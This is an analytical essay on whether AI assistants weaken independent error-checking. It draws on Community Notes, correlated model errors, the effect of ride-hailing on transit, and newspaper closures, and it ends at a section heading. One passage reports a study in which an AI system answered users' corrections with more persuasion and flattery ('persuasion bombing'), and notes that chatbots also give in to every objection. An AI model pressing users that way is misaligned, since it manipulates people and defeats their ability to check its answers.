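Many people who ask a chatbot about their health also seem to have a doctor. Physicians Practice's *7 ways to handle the patient who brought AI to the visit* (2026) cites a survey in which 59% of recent users turned to AI before a visit and 56% after one. This seems to count against the view that assistants mostly serve people with no adviser. But those people kept their appointments. The effect on error-checking depends on how many people skipped a visit they would otherwise have made, which can't be determined from the number of users with or without a doctor.

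### Less pressure to repair the institutions

Wachter's question concerns one person on one day and takes the supply of doctors as given. Over several years, assistants could change that supply. A small clinic that depends on routine visits might have to close if its patients took their routine questions to an assistant. Those patients would then have nowhere else to go. If asked what they would have done without the assistant, they would truthfully answer "nothing", and the assistant would look entirely beneficial even though it had helped to close the clinic.

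Political pressure to fund legal aid could weaken too. The Legal Services Corporation bases its request to Congress for $2.1 billion partly on the number of eligible people its grantees turn away. If those people ask an assistant instead of applying, the number falls even if the assistant's advice is poor. A legislator looking for savings could then cite the fall as evidence that legal aid needs less money.

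This resembles the Nigerian railway, except that the shippers who left the railway were the customers best able to force a change. People who can't afford a lawyer had little influence to begin with, so little pressure for change may be lost when they turn to assistants. The pressure that existed wasn't closing the gap in Britain, where the share of adults who may need financial advice and don't get it rose between 2017 and 2024.

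Wachter thinks primary care may be impossible to fix if a doctor has to oversee everything, and that handing the simple cases to assistants would free doctors for the difficult ones. That is plausible when the work recommended for a primary care doctor exceeds 24 hours a day. But whoever pays for the doctors could also use the time saved to employ fewer of them.

Shpiner would like medical practices to offer their own assistant. Patients could ask it questions overnight, and staff would review the conversations within a day or so, much as an emergency department nurse checks the previous day's discharges for anything missed. A patient who mentioned bleeding from the ear would get a quick call. Staff might also notice that several patients were asking about the same antacid, which they can't do when each patient asks ChatGPT at home. But many practices don't have the staff time for these reviews,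 and people with no doctor would still be using an assistant whose conversations no doctor reads.

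## The case that AI can do the checking, and whether its mistakes are independent

An AI system could read the conversations that no doctor reads. It could go through a thousand health websites overnight and find the one with the false claim about the antacid. If AI can both answer questions and check for errors, lost visits to pharmacists and librarians matter much less, because errors will reach a checker anyway.

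There is good evidence that AI finds errors people have missed. It is less clear how much a second AI opinion adds to the first, or whether people will keep noticing AI's own errors.

### Corrections on a social network

The social network X attaches corrections to misleading posts through a system called Community Notes. Volunteers propose notes and rate one another's, and a note appears under a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes too, although people still rate them.

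Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI note writer on X for three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 (unhelpful) to 1 (helpful), politically moderate raters rated human notes about 0.79 and AI notes about 0.10 higher. The gap was smaller among raters with stronger political leanings, especially on the right.

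Even so, only 13% of the AI notes were shown publicly, compared with 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker put this down partly to timing. X showed posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so the human notes usually came first and collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher. The AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. A sourced note that people who normally disagree find helpful is probably right more often than most, though it can still be wrong.

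X's own AI writer works on a much larger scale. In June 2026 it produced 52% of the notes that raters approved, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by people who work on Community Notes. By September the daily number of approved notes was 86% higher than a year earlier.

Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones, but their figures suggest some substitution. If people write at most 48% of approved notes, and the total is 1.86 times the old one, they write at most 0.89 times as many as before. For every 100 approved notes there used to be, AI has added about 97 and people write about 11 fewer, a diversion ratio of roughly 0.1. This is a rough estimate, because the two percentages come from different months and volunteers might have left anyway. The gain in approved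 notes still looks worth the loss of human-written ones, as long as people keep rating. The raters are the independent check on the notes, and they would do this less well if they started asking an assistant how to vote.

### Errors in papers and answer keys

Scientific papers are a harder test, since expert reviewers have already approved them. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 papers from three leading machine learning venues. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it flagged and confirmed 83.2% of them. About one in six was a false alarm, and someone has to work out which ones. The 83.2% figure doesn't measure how many mistakes the checker missed.

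Human reviewers don't set a very high standard. *FLAWS* (2025) cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers overlooked major errors and recommended accepting the flawed papers. It also cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 struggled when asked to review a paper but did better when asked to look for errors, much as the nurses did better with a more specific checklist.

Once a checker has found an error, an author or journal still has to correct the paper and tell the people who relied on it.

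For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for 50 unpublished physics research problems with checkable answers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 per problem. It seemed at first to have failed several more, but when the researchers went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. In every such case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

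Other physics tests have the same problem. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) re-examined 98 rejected questions from an expert-written set of 202. It attributed 86 of the rejections to errors in the test and 8 to errors by the model. In a second set, 30 of 50 questions had errors.

AI can now find mistakes that experts made in their own field. But in these cases a specialist and a model had each worked out an answer, much as the pharmacist and the nurse did with the chemotherapy dose, and somebody looked into why the answers differed. If Astra had made the same mistake as the specialist, there would have been no difference for anyone to look into.

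The other AI systems in the physics study show how easily that can happen. Gemini and GLM both took five-dimensional formulas from a published paper and applied them to a four-dimensional problem. Without web access, three systems calculated lengths on that problem instead of areas. Astra solved every problem that any of the other systems solved, so asking them all would not have produced a solution to the one it failed.

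### What five opinions are worth

Statisticians can calculate how much overlapping checks reduce error. Suppose n checkers each estimate a quantity, such as the right dose, and their estimates are averaged. Each checker's error has the same variance, σ², which measures how widely the errors scatter. The correlation between any two checkers' errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

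The sum of the n errors has a variance of nσ² from the checkers individually, plus n(n − 1)ρσ² because their errors tend to move together. Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

With m independent checkers the variance of the average would be just σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent checkers that would do as well:

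m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Five checkers whose errors correlate at 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent checkers. A hundred count as less than 1.7, because m cannot exceed 1/ρ. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) reached the same general conclusion and called such upper limits "remarkably low".

The formula describes scatter, so it leaves out any mistake that all the checkers make to the same degree. As *Decision System Engineering* (2026) points out, averaging does not reduce this shared error. If every checker has learned from the same false web page, adding a tenth won't correct the mistake.

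An average correlation also doesn't determine how often every checker fails at once, as Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* Suppose three checkers look at four claims. All three get the first claim wrong, and each also gets a different one of the other claims wrong. Each checker is wrong twice, and any two are wrong together once, as often as chance would predict. Now suppose all three get the first claim right, and a different pair gets each of the other claims wrong. Each checker is still wrong twice, and any two are wrong together once. The correlation is zero in both cases, but in the first, one claim in four gets past all three checkers, and in the second, none does.

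Chen found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 5.2% of maths problems, more than twice the rate implied by the correlations between pairs of models. That is only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

### How often models make the same mistake

Several studies have applied the formula to AI systems that make judgments or estimates. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked models which of two AI-written responses was better. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 AI judges to validate product labels for online shops. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models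 for rough numerical estimates.

| Study | Checkers | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 judges based on five small open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 judges | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | One small model asked 30 times | 0.91 | 1.1 |

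Asking the same model again is nearly useless as a check, and switching to a different company's model helps less than people might expect. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Better models still share mistakes. The three leading models in the table were right about 92% of the time, far more often than the small ones, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of several hundred models, had already found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes. Shared training data is one plausible cause, but the experiments don't establish why this happens.

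Because models often make the same mistakes, a majority vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote didn't show which one. Looking up the statute would be a better check, because mistakes made that way don't come from what the models have memorised.

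There are exceptions. The panel of 21 judges in the SynthAVE study beat every individual judge, even though it counted as fewer than three independent ones. Hossain and colleagues roughly doubled the effective number by adding five small open models to six leading ones, although the mixed panel's votes were slightly less accurate than those of the three best models alone. The errors of Claude and Gemini correlated at only 0.12 in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), but in Kohli's panel a Claude and a Gemini model were the most similar pair, at 0.60. How well two models check each other seems to depend a lot on the task.

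The faulty physics tests also suggest that some of these correlations are too high. If the official answer is wrong, every model that gets the question right appears to make the same error. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 4% of the official answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are wrong, and that each model independently makes real mistakes on 4% of the questions. The models would score about 92%, like the three leading ones above, and their apparent errors would correlate at 0.46 even though their real mistakes were unrelated. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of faulty answers and found it small, but they used the weaker panel, where real mistakes are far more common.

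### Whether human experts are more independent

All this would matter less if human experts were just as alike, and to some extent they are, since doctors read the same textbooks.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the forecasts of three older models (GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors correlated at 0.77, while Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The forecasts were scored against actual events, so faulty answer keys are not a concern. But some of the correlation comes from events that nobody could have predicted. If two perfect forecasters both give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads, their errors are identical whichever way it lands. The human range also comes from earlier research, not from the same questions, so the real gap between models and humans may be smaller.

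Kohli estimates that panels of people count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, about twice as many as the AI panels. But Kohli treated whatever most people said as the right answer, so a mistake that most people shared counted as correct. This makes people look more independent than they are.

Radiology offers a more direct comparison, because hospitals sometimes have two doctors read the same X-ray. In one experiment in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review*, which used 100 chest X-rays, a single reader detected 33% of lung cancers and two readers working separately detected 46%. If a cancer counted as found whenever either reader spotted it, two readers whose misses were unrelated would have found 55%. The shortfall implies a correlation of about 0.4 between their misses, similar to many of the AI panels. The popular contrast between diverse humans and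 identical machines is therefore exaggerated, though one experiment of this size can't show how experts compare with models in general.

People and models tend to make different mistakes, and a mixed team can take advantage of that. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined doctors' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with those of five models from around 2024. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list, an individual doctor included it 30% to 38% of the time. Groups containing both doctors and models diagnosed more accurately than groups of either kind alone, even though most of the models were better than the average doctor.

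*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) supports the same conclusion. People did worst on maths and reasoning and best on questions about images, while 18 AI models showed the opposite pattern.

Doctors may have less to add as models improve. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two groups of doctors diagnosed 40 cases. In 13 cases, only the model was right, and in 4, everyone was wrong. The doctors got no case right that the model got wrong. Rare diseases suit a system trained on so much text, so this may not hold for common illnesses. Where it does hold, a doctor who checks the model's diagnosis is unlikely to catch its mistakes, and the best remaining check is one independent of both, such as a blood test.

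### Whether users notice

Most people who ask an assistant a question have no second model or specialist to compare its answer with, so they are the only check on it. Conner-Simons, in *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, describes an MIT Media Lab study that followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news headlines and their pictures were genuine. They were 21% more accurate with a chatbot's help, but by the fourth week their accuracy without it on new items had fallen 15 percentage points below where it started. About a quarter of the participants felt they were improving even as their performance declined.

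This is worrying, because a reader who can't spot a fake story without help can't spot the chatbot's mistakes either. But the study is small, with about 50 news items, and some of the decline could come from boredom or from harder items in later weeks. People whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to do better on their own later than those whose chatbot told them the answer, although asking questions took longer. A company that wants its users to come back for quick answers has little reason to build the slower version.

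A user who notices an error may also have to argue with the AI about it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study of professionals at Boston Consulting Group who tried to expose mistakes in an AI system's output. When they pushed back, the system made more attempts to persuade them, including with flattery, which the researchers called "persuasion bombing". Axios notes that chatbots also do the opposite, admitting the mistake and then making another.

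Either habit makes a challenge less useful. If a consultant drops a correct objection to a chatbot's answer, her opinion is no longer an independent check, and anyone who later counts her agreement as a second opinion is counting the chatbot's answer twice. If the chatbot gives in to every objection, she can't tell from its agreement whether she was right.

Some errors give users nothing to notice. In a Yale study that Axios also reports, AI-written drafts of medical notes often left out important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted. The man with the heart tablet would also have no reason to suspect an answer that left out the antacid.

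Outside checkers can still catch what users miss. *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality, went to press with several made-up or misattributed quotations, and the *New York Times* found them. Finding them took reporters willing to call people or look up what they had said.

### Rarer errors and fewer checks

Models keep getting better, so users have fewer and fewer errors to catch. For the person asking, that is probably the most important fact. But people also check less for errors when they rarely find any.

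Suppose checking an answer properly takes five minutes. A user will find an error about every 50 minutes if one answer in ten is wrong, but only about every eight hours if one in a hundred is, and most people will sensibly stop long before that. In a March 2026 paper that Axios cites, the main reason service workers didn't check AI-written content was that nobody was paying attention to the errors.

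In a made-up example, an assistant gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. Users check half the answers and catch 50 errors, so 50 get through. A better model makes only 20 errors, but users now check one answer in twenty, so they catch 1 and 19 get through.

The users are better off, since they now hold 19 false beliefs between them instead of 50. A better model can leave more errors uncaught only if it improves slightly while users check much less. If it made 80 errors and users checked a tenth of the answers, 72 errors would go uncaught.

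The result is less good for everybody else, because users now catch 5% of errors instead of 50%, and the number that anyone could report has fallen from 50 to 1. How much this matters depends on whether the 19 remaining errors are related. If they are unrelated, a report about one wouldn't have helped with the others, but if the assistant is repeating one false claim to 19 people, a single report could have corrected it for all of them. An error like that in Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, can reach a very large audience. And since leading models share many of their mistakes, people who ask a second assistant may hear the same claim again.

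Companies could do some of this checking themselves, and they have more resources than any single user. A company that paid experts to examine a random sample of its answers would keep finding rare errors after its users had stopped looking. If one answer in a hundred were wrong, a sample of 5,000 would contain about 50 errors. But the experts would need evidence from outside the model, or they would tend to approve wrong answers that they also believed.

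### When many people learn from a few models

Shared mistakes also matter when people use AI to learn or to produce their own work, because users may end up thinking more alike. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) found that, on questions with no single right answer, sixteen models from ten different families amounted to fewer than two voices.

Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, simulate generations of people who each try to copy the most skilled person they can find. Most fall short, but occasionally someone surpasses the person they copied and is copied by the next generation. Progress in the model therefore depends on unusual results as well as on the average.

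In the simulation, AI raises the average result and makes results more alike. People who let it do most of the work halve both their copying errors and the spread of their results. People who only take its suggestions cut their errors by a fifth and the spread by a twentieth. The first group is ahead at the start, but the second overtakes it after 18 generations. Individuals still switch to letting AI do most of the work because doing so makes each of them better off immediately.

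Zhong and colleagues were thinking mainly of creative work, but an unusual person is also useful when everyone else believes the same false thing. Their result depends on assuming that AI narrows the spread this much, and on leaving out any discoveries that AI makes itself, which is a serious omission. Related economic models, which treat AI as an aggregator of what people already know, depend on their own assumptions about how much people keep learning for themselves.

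Spiro looked for signs that human judgment was already converging on the models'. On 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people's forecasts moved towards the forecasts the models later gave, but no further than the general drift towards the truth could explain. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it measured. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and far more accurate as a group than any of the three models, so they have less reason than most people to copy one.

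## What earlier shifts to more convenient services did

When Uber and Lyft began offering cheap rides in San Francisco in 2012, people argued about them much as they now argue about AI assistants. Critics expected the apps to take passengers from public transport. Supporters said they would serve trips that buses and taxis served badly, and would take some people to the station. Researchers have since tested both claims, and their results vary with the city and with what they count.

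Transport is useful for learning whether people really switched services, but it is little help in studying the loss of error-checking, because bus passengers don't catch errors for anyone else. Newspapers are a better case for studying that loss. They lost much of their advertising to the internet, and economists have measured what happened where they shrank or closed.

### Uber and the bus

*Just a better taxi?* (Rayle, Dai and colleagues, 2016) reports on 380 surveys collected in May and June 2014 in three lively districts of San Francisco, from people who had used a ride-hailing app that evening or in the previous two weeks. Asked how they would have made the trip if the apps had not been available, 33% said by public transport, a diversion ratio of about 0.33. According to an adaptation of the study in Access Magazine, 92% would have made the trip anyway, so only 8% of the rides were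 wholly new.

Few of these riders lacked public transport. US DOT's *Comparison of ridesharing and public transit trip times* (2018) reports that only 6% gave this as a reason for choosing the app. The average trip took 22 minutes and would have taken 33 by bus or train. These riders were like patients who have a doctor but face a long wait. But the surveyors worked only on Wednesday to Saturday evenings and mostly met people who were going out. Commuters might have answered differently, and riders can be wrong about what they would have done otherwise.

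Hall, Palsson and Price (2018), in *Is Uber a substitute or complement for public transit?*, looked at passenger numbers instead. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group exposed to something with the change in a similar group that was not. Uber reached American metropolitan areas at different times, roughly from the largest to the smallest, so they could compare ridership in areas it had reached with ridership in areas it had not yet reached. They controlled for each area's own trend, the season, fuel prices and employment.

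Two years after Uber arrived, ridership at the average transit agency was about 5% higher than it would otherwise have been, probably because Uber fills gaps in the timetable. Someone can take the train to a concert and an Uber home, or commute by bus knowing she can get back quickly if her child falls ill.

The method assumes that ridership would have followed its earlier trends without Uber. Hall and colleagues found no sign that ridership was already diverging before Uber arrived, which supports this assumption. But the estimate is not very precise, and the average effect of Uber's presence, regardless of how many people used it, was close to zero.

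A third group of researchers studied San Francisco alone. They divided the city into 981 zones and the day into four periods, then compared bus boardings in 2010, before the apps, with boardings in 2015. They also had records of where and when Uber and Lyft cars picked people up. Bus ridership fell furthest below expectations where the cars were busiest, as it would if the apps were taking bus passengers. The net loss was about 10% of bus ridership. They found no significant effect on light rail.

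This loss was not visible in the raw passenger count, which rose by 0.3%. Ridership should have risen much more, because employment in the city had grown by about a quarter and the buses were running 11% more miles. A pharmacy in an ageing town could likewise have as many visitors as ever and still be losing questions to AI assistants.

### Why all three findings can be true

The San Francisco survey and the bus study agree quite well when their figures are put in the same units. In 2015 Uber and Lyft carried very roughly 137,000 passengers a day within the city. If 30% of them would otherwise have used public transport, and three-quarters of those would have gone by bus, with an average of 1.25 boardings per trip, then the buses lost about 39,000 boardings a day, or 8% of their total.

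The national figure of 5% is an average that counts every agency equally, so a small-town bus service has as much weight as New York's subway. Suppose an agency with 10 million passengers loses 10% of them, while nine agencies with 100,000 each gain 7%. The average agency would gain 5.3%, but total ridership would fall by 937,000 passengers.

The actual pattern was similar but weaker. Transit agencies with below-median ridership gained about 6% when Uber arrived, and larger ones lost about 2%. When Hall and colleagues weighted each agency by its ridership, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. In metropolitan areas with fewer than 280,000 people, ridership fell by nearly 6%. The biggest gains went to small agencies in large areas, such as suburban bus services, perhaps because their timetables had the most gaps and more of their passengers could afford an occasional Uber ride.

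San Francisco, where Uber started, has a large agency in a large area. For that combination, the national estimates are slightly negative on one measure of Uber's presence and slightly positive on another. They don't rule out a substantial loss there.

Grant and Sturgeon (2024), in *Does Uber reduce public transit ridership?*, found losses on the region's trains as well. They used hourly passenger counts between every pair of stations on the BART rail network from 2009 to 2018. By 2018, BART was carrying 60,000 to 85,000 fewer passengers a day than expected from its earlier growth. The losses were large at night and on airport trips but modest in commuting hours, so people seem to have switched mainly for trips where the train was least convenient.

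That prediction assumes that growth from the years after a recession would have continued, but it might have slowed anyway. Grant and Sturgeon also estimate the lost fares at $100 million in 2013, which looks high because they say people were only starting to adopt the apps that year.

The relationship between a new service and an older one may also change as the new one matures. *Substitution or Complement?* (Jin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) classified nearly 17 million ride-hailing trips in Shanghai from September 2022. About 9% could have been made by public transport, and another 9% took people to or from a station. In an earlier study of the city, based on 2016 data, the share that could have been made by public transport was 15% to 38%, and the share to or from a station was 5% to 10%.

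But Jin and colleagues counted a trip in Shanghai as a substitute if a reasonably quick and cheap route by public transport existed, whether or not the passenger would have taken it. The 9% becomes anything from 5% to 22% depending on how "reasonably" is defined. They also used a new way of identifying trips to stations, so part of the change since 2016 may come from the method. Counting the questions in an assistant's chats that a pharmacist could have answered would similarly include questions that people would never have taken to a pharmacist, so the total could be far higher than the number the pharmacist actually lost.

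### When lost passengers lead to worse service

Passengers who leave a bus route can make it worse for those who stay. The operator collects less in fares and runs fewer buses, so the remaining passengers wait longer and some of them leave too. A University of California, Davis study reported by 48 Hills (2024) found that ride-hailing most often replaced public transport in its sample. According to the study, the lost revenue "may lead to a cycle of decline".

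The size of the decline depends on how strongly passengers react to service cuts and how strongly the operator reacts to losing passengers. In San Francisco, 11% more bus service brought in about 7% more passengers, so suppose that a 10% cut in service drives away 6% of them. If an app takes 10% of a route's passengers and the operator cuts service by 10%, another 6% leave. The operator then cuts 6% more, a further 3.6% leave, and so on. The losses add up to 10 / (1 − 0.6), or 25% of the original passengers, including the 10% who left for the app.

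Subsidies weaken the spiral considerably. If fares cover a quarter of the costs, losing 10% of passengers removes only 2.5% of the budget, and the total loss comes to just under 12%. (A subsidy was also what let the managers of Hirschman's Nigerian railway ignore their departing customers.)

The spiral is plausible, but these studies found little sign of it. San Francisco increased its bus service while the apps were spreading. Hall and colleagues noted that their main estimates held the level of service constant and so would miss any passengers lost through service cuts. Their results were much the same without that control.

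A service can also face cuts before its users leave. In *The "Waymo Will Make Transit Obsolete" Argument*, the transit consultant Walker (2026) describes increasingly open calls in the United States and Canada to let public transport wither because driverless taxis will replace it. He replies that many bus passengers can't afford Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi service, which charges about as much as Uber. Robotaxis also operate only in certain cities, and dense cities don't have room for everyone to travel by car. He blames "elite projection", the habit among fortunate people of treating their own experience as a guide to everyone's choices. A council could make the same mistake if it closed a library because all the councillors use ChatGPT.

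### Robotaxis so far

Robotaxi use has grown quickly from a small base. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, counted 13.8 million Waymo trips in California between August 2023 and December 2025, with growth averaging 15% a month. Yet only 5% of American adults had ridden in a driverless car by February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026).

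Waymo presents its service as a complement to public transport. In *Introducing transit rewards* (2026), it reports that more than half of its riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix use public transport. It also announces a $2.85 credit, the price of a San Francisco bus fare, for Bay Area riders who take a Waymo and public transport within two hours of each other. *Advocates Skeptical About Waymo's 'Transit Rewards' Program* (Rudick, 2026) reports that transit advocates think the scheme could help regional rail but is no substitute for good bus service.

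If half of Waymo's riders also use the bus, that overlap alone doesn't show whether the cars are taking them to the bus stop or replacing some of their bus trips. Similarly, surveys finding that people who use health chatbots also have doctors don't show whether the chatbots replace some visits.

The data company YipitData used ride receipts to follow established Uber customers in three markets. Some of them started using Waymo in late 2025. Their Uber rides fell no more than other customers' did, while their total rides rose by 11%. The extra rides must have replaced something else, such as driving, walking, taking the bus or staying at home, but the receipts can't show which. There were only 268 new Waymo users, and they were unusually heavy Uber users, so they may not resemble later customers.

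### What happened when Google News closed

Google News lists headlines and short extracts from many publishers, with links to the full articles. Publishers complained that people read the extracts without opening the articles. After Spain passed a law requiring such aggregators to pay for extracts, Google closed the Spanish edition in December 2014. The closure let economists study what happens when a convenient service disappears.

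In *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021) compared people who had used Google News with similar people who hadn't. After Google News closed in Spain, the former users read about 20% less news overall and viewed about 10% fewer pages on publishers' sites. Small publishers bore most of the loss, while large publishers' total traffic didn't change significantly. People kept visiting their favourite newspapers but read less breaking news and fewer stories that those papers didn't cover well.

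In *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, Calzada and Gil (2020) used difference-in-differences to estimate that daily visits to Spanish news sites fell by 8% to 14% after Google News closed in Spain in December 2014. In Germany, where publishers could refuse to let Google show extracts, they found no significant change in visits to the outlets that refused as a group, but visits to those owned by Axel Springer, a large publisher, fell by 8%.

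An earlier American dispute had a similar result. Around the start of 2010, Google News stopped carrying articles from the Associated Press, a news agency, while Yahoo News kept them. Chiou and Tucker (2017) found in *Content Aggregation by Platforms* that Google News users then became less likely to visit other sites to read further.

So Google News mostly sent readers to publishers, despite the publishers' fears. But the effect of removing it isn't quite the reverse of the effect of introducing it. Spanish readers had built their habits around Google News, and over several years they might have found other routes to the small publishers.

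A bigger problem with applying this result to assistants is that an assistant's answer is like an extract long enough to make the article unnecessary for many readers. In *Attention Allocation in Information-Rich Environments*, Dellarocas, Sutanto and colleagues (2016) varied how much of each article a Swiss news app showed, and found that people were less likely to open an article when the app showed more of it. Google's AI Overviews may work the same way, so their effect on visits needs measuring directly.

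The Swiss experiments also showed why publishers can't easily solve this themselves. When several articles on the same story appeared together, readers were more likely to choose one with a longer extract. Each publisher therefore gains by showing longer extracts than its rivals, even though publishers as a group lose visits when they all do it.

### Craigslist and the newsroom

Craigslist, a website of mostly free classified advertisements, spread across American cities from 1995. Unlike Google News, it didn't carry news. But newspapers had been using the income from small ads for flats, jobs and used cars to pay for reporting, so a reader who sold his sofa on Craigslist left the newsroom with a little less money, probably without knowing it.

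Seamans and Zhu (2014), in *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets*, compared newspapers that relied heavily on classified advertising with newspapers that didn't, before and after Craigslist reached their area. The dependent papers cut their classified rates by about 21% more than the others. Their subscription prices rose by about 3% and their circulation fell by about 4%. Seamans and Zhu also estimate that Craigslist saved people placing ads $5 billion between 2000 and 2007.

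Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2024) studied Craigslist's effects on newsrooms and elections in *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*. They too compared newspapers that had relied more on classified ads with those that had relied less, which helps separate Craigslist's effect from the internet's other effects at the time. After Craigslist arrived, the papers that had relied more on classifieds cut staff, especially editors who covered politics. Those papers then published less about politics and lost readers. In elections, more people voted for one party across the ballot, and ideologically extreme candidates did better.

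Readership fell most steeply among people with a strong interest in politics, which is some evidence against the idea that a newspaper's most demanding readers are the last to cancel. If these were also the people who wrote in about mistakes, the papers lost critics as well as income, though people interested in politics don't necessarily notice a wrong figure. The newspapers' decline is also closer to a real spiral than anything in the San Francisco bus figures, since less money led to thinner coverage, which drove readers away.

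### Towns that lost a newspaper

When a newspaper closes, even people who never read it can lose money. *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (Gao, Lee and Murphy, 2020) studied what American local governments pay to borrow. After a newspaper closed, borrowing costs rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points. At 0.1 points, a town that borrows $10 million for ten years pays an extra $100,000. Government wages and deficits also rose, which fits the idea that officials spend less carefully when no reporter is watching.

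Newspapers tend to close in places that are already declining, where lenders charge more anyway. So Gao and colleagues compared counties that lost a newspaper with similar neighbouring counties, and concluded that local economic conditions didn't explain the increase in borrowing costs. The comparison makes the result more credible, but neighbouring counties can still differ in ways that economic data don't capture.

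Companies also seem to behave worse after a local newspaper closes. Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022), in *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town*, studied the local plants and offices of publicly listed companies and found that recorded violations of the law rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. The small rise in violations may be an underestimate, because it includes only those that regulators found. If reporters had been helping regulators find violations, some would have gone unrecorded after the paper closed.

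The *Cincinnati Post* closed on the last day of 2007, a date fixed 30 years in advance. This makes it an unusually clean case, because a sudden local slump can't have determined the timing. In *Do Newspapers Matter?*, Schulhofer-Wohl and Garrido (2013) compared the Kentucky suburbs that had relied most on the *Post* with others nearby. In the more reliant suburbs, fewer candidates ran for local office the following year, incumbents became more likely to win and fewer people voted.

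This happened even though the rival *Enquirer* at least temporarily increased its coverage of the *Post*'s old strongholds. Turnout was still lower in 2010, but the other effects had faded. The estimates are imprecise and come from the closure of one paper with a circulation of 27,000.

*The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson, 2011) covers far more cases, mainly American daily papers from 1869 to 1928. An additional newspaper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points, and most of that effect came from the first paper in a market. If other kinds of checking work the same way, a small town that loses its only newspaper or pharmacy may lose most of its protection against errors, far more than a city would lose if one of its five newspapers or twenty pharmacies closed.

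None of these studies counted errors directly. Higher borrowing costs and more violations would be expected if fewer mistakes and abuses came to light, but turnout and party-line voting are less direct evidence of that. People may vote less, for example, because nobody has told them who is standing.

### From newspapers and buses to assistants

Assistants probably act more like Google News for some institutions and more like Craigslist for others. Someone who takes an Uber to the station still needs the train, and someone who asks an assistant about a prescription still needs a pharmacy to dispense it, where she might also mention her antacid. But a reader who learns from an assistant what the council decided last night no longer needs to visit the newspaper to find out. News and reference works are therefore more exposed to complete substitution than medicine is.

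Craigslist also shows that counting diverted questions can miss the damage. Suppose a solicitor's firm earns most of its profit from simple wills and uses some of it to fund a free advice evening, where staff notice that a local landlord is using an unlawful contract. If the firm loses a third of its wills work to assistants, it might cancel the evening, even though the tenants still want to come. The diversion ratio for tenants' questions would be zero. Predicting this kind of loss requires knowing which services fund the checking and whether assistants compete with them.

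Assistants could have milder effects than Craigslist, which took advertising income from newspapers but did none of their reporting. An AI system can compare a council's accounts with the previous year's, and could do so in towns that have had no reporter for a decade. But somebody still has to run those checks and pay for them.

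## Are AI answers replacing visits to Wikipedia and news sites?

Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024 and had extended them to more than 100 countries by early 2025. Because an overview often answers the question outright, publishers fear that it leads to many more zero-click searches, which end without a visit to any of the listed pages. An experiment that hid the overviews from randomly chosen people suggests that publishers are right this time, although Google News, which once raised the same fear, turned out to send them readers.

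### Hiding the overviews

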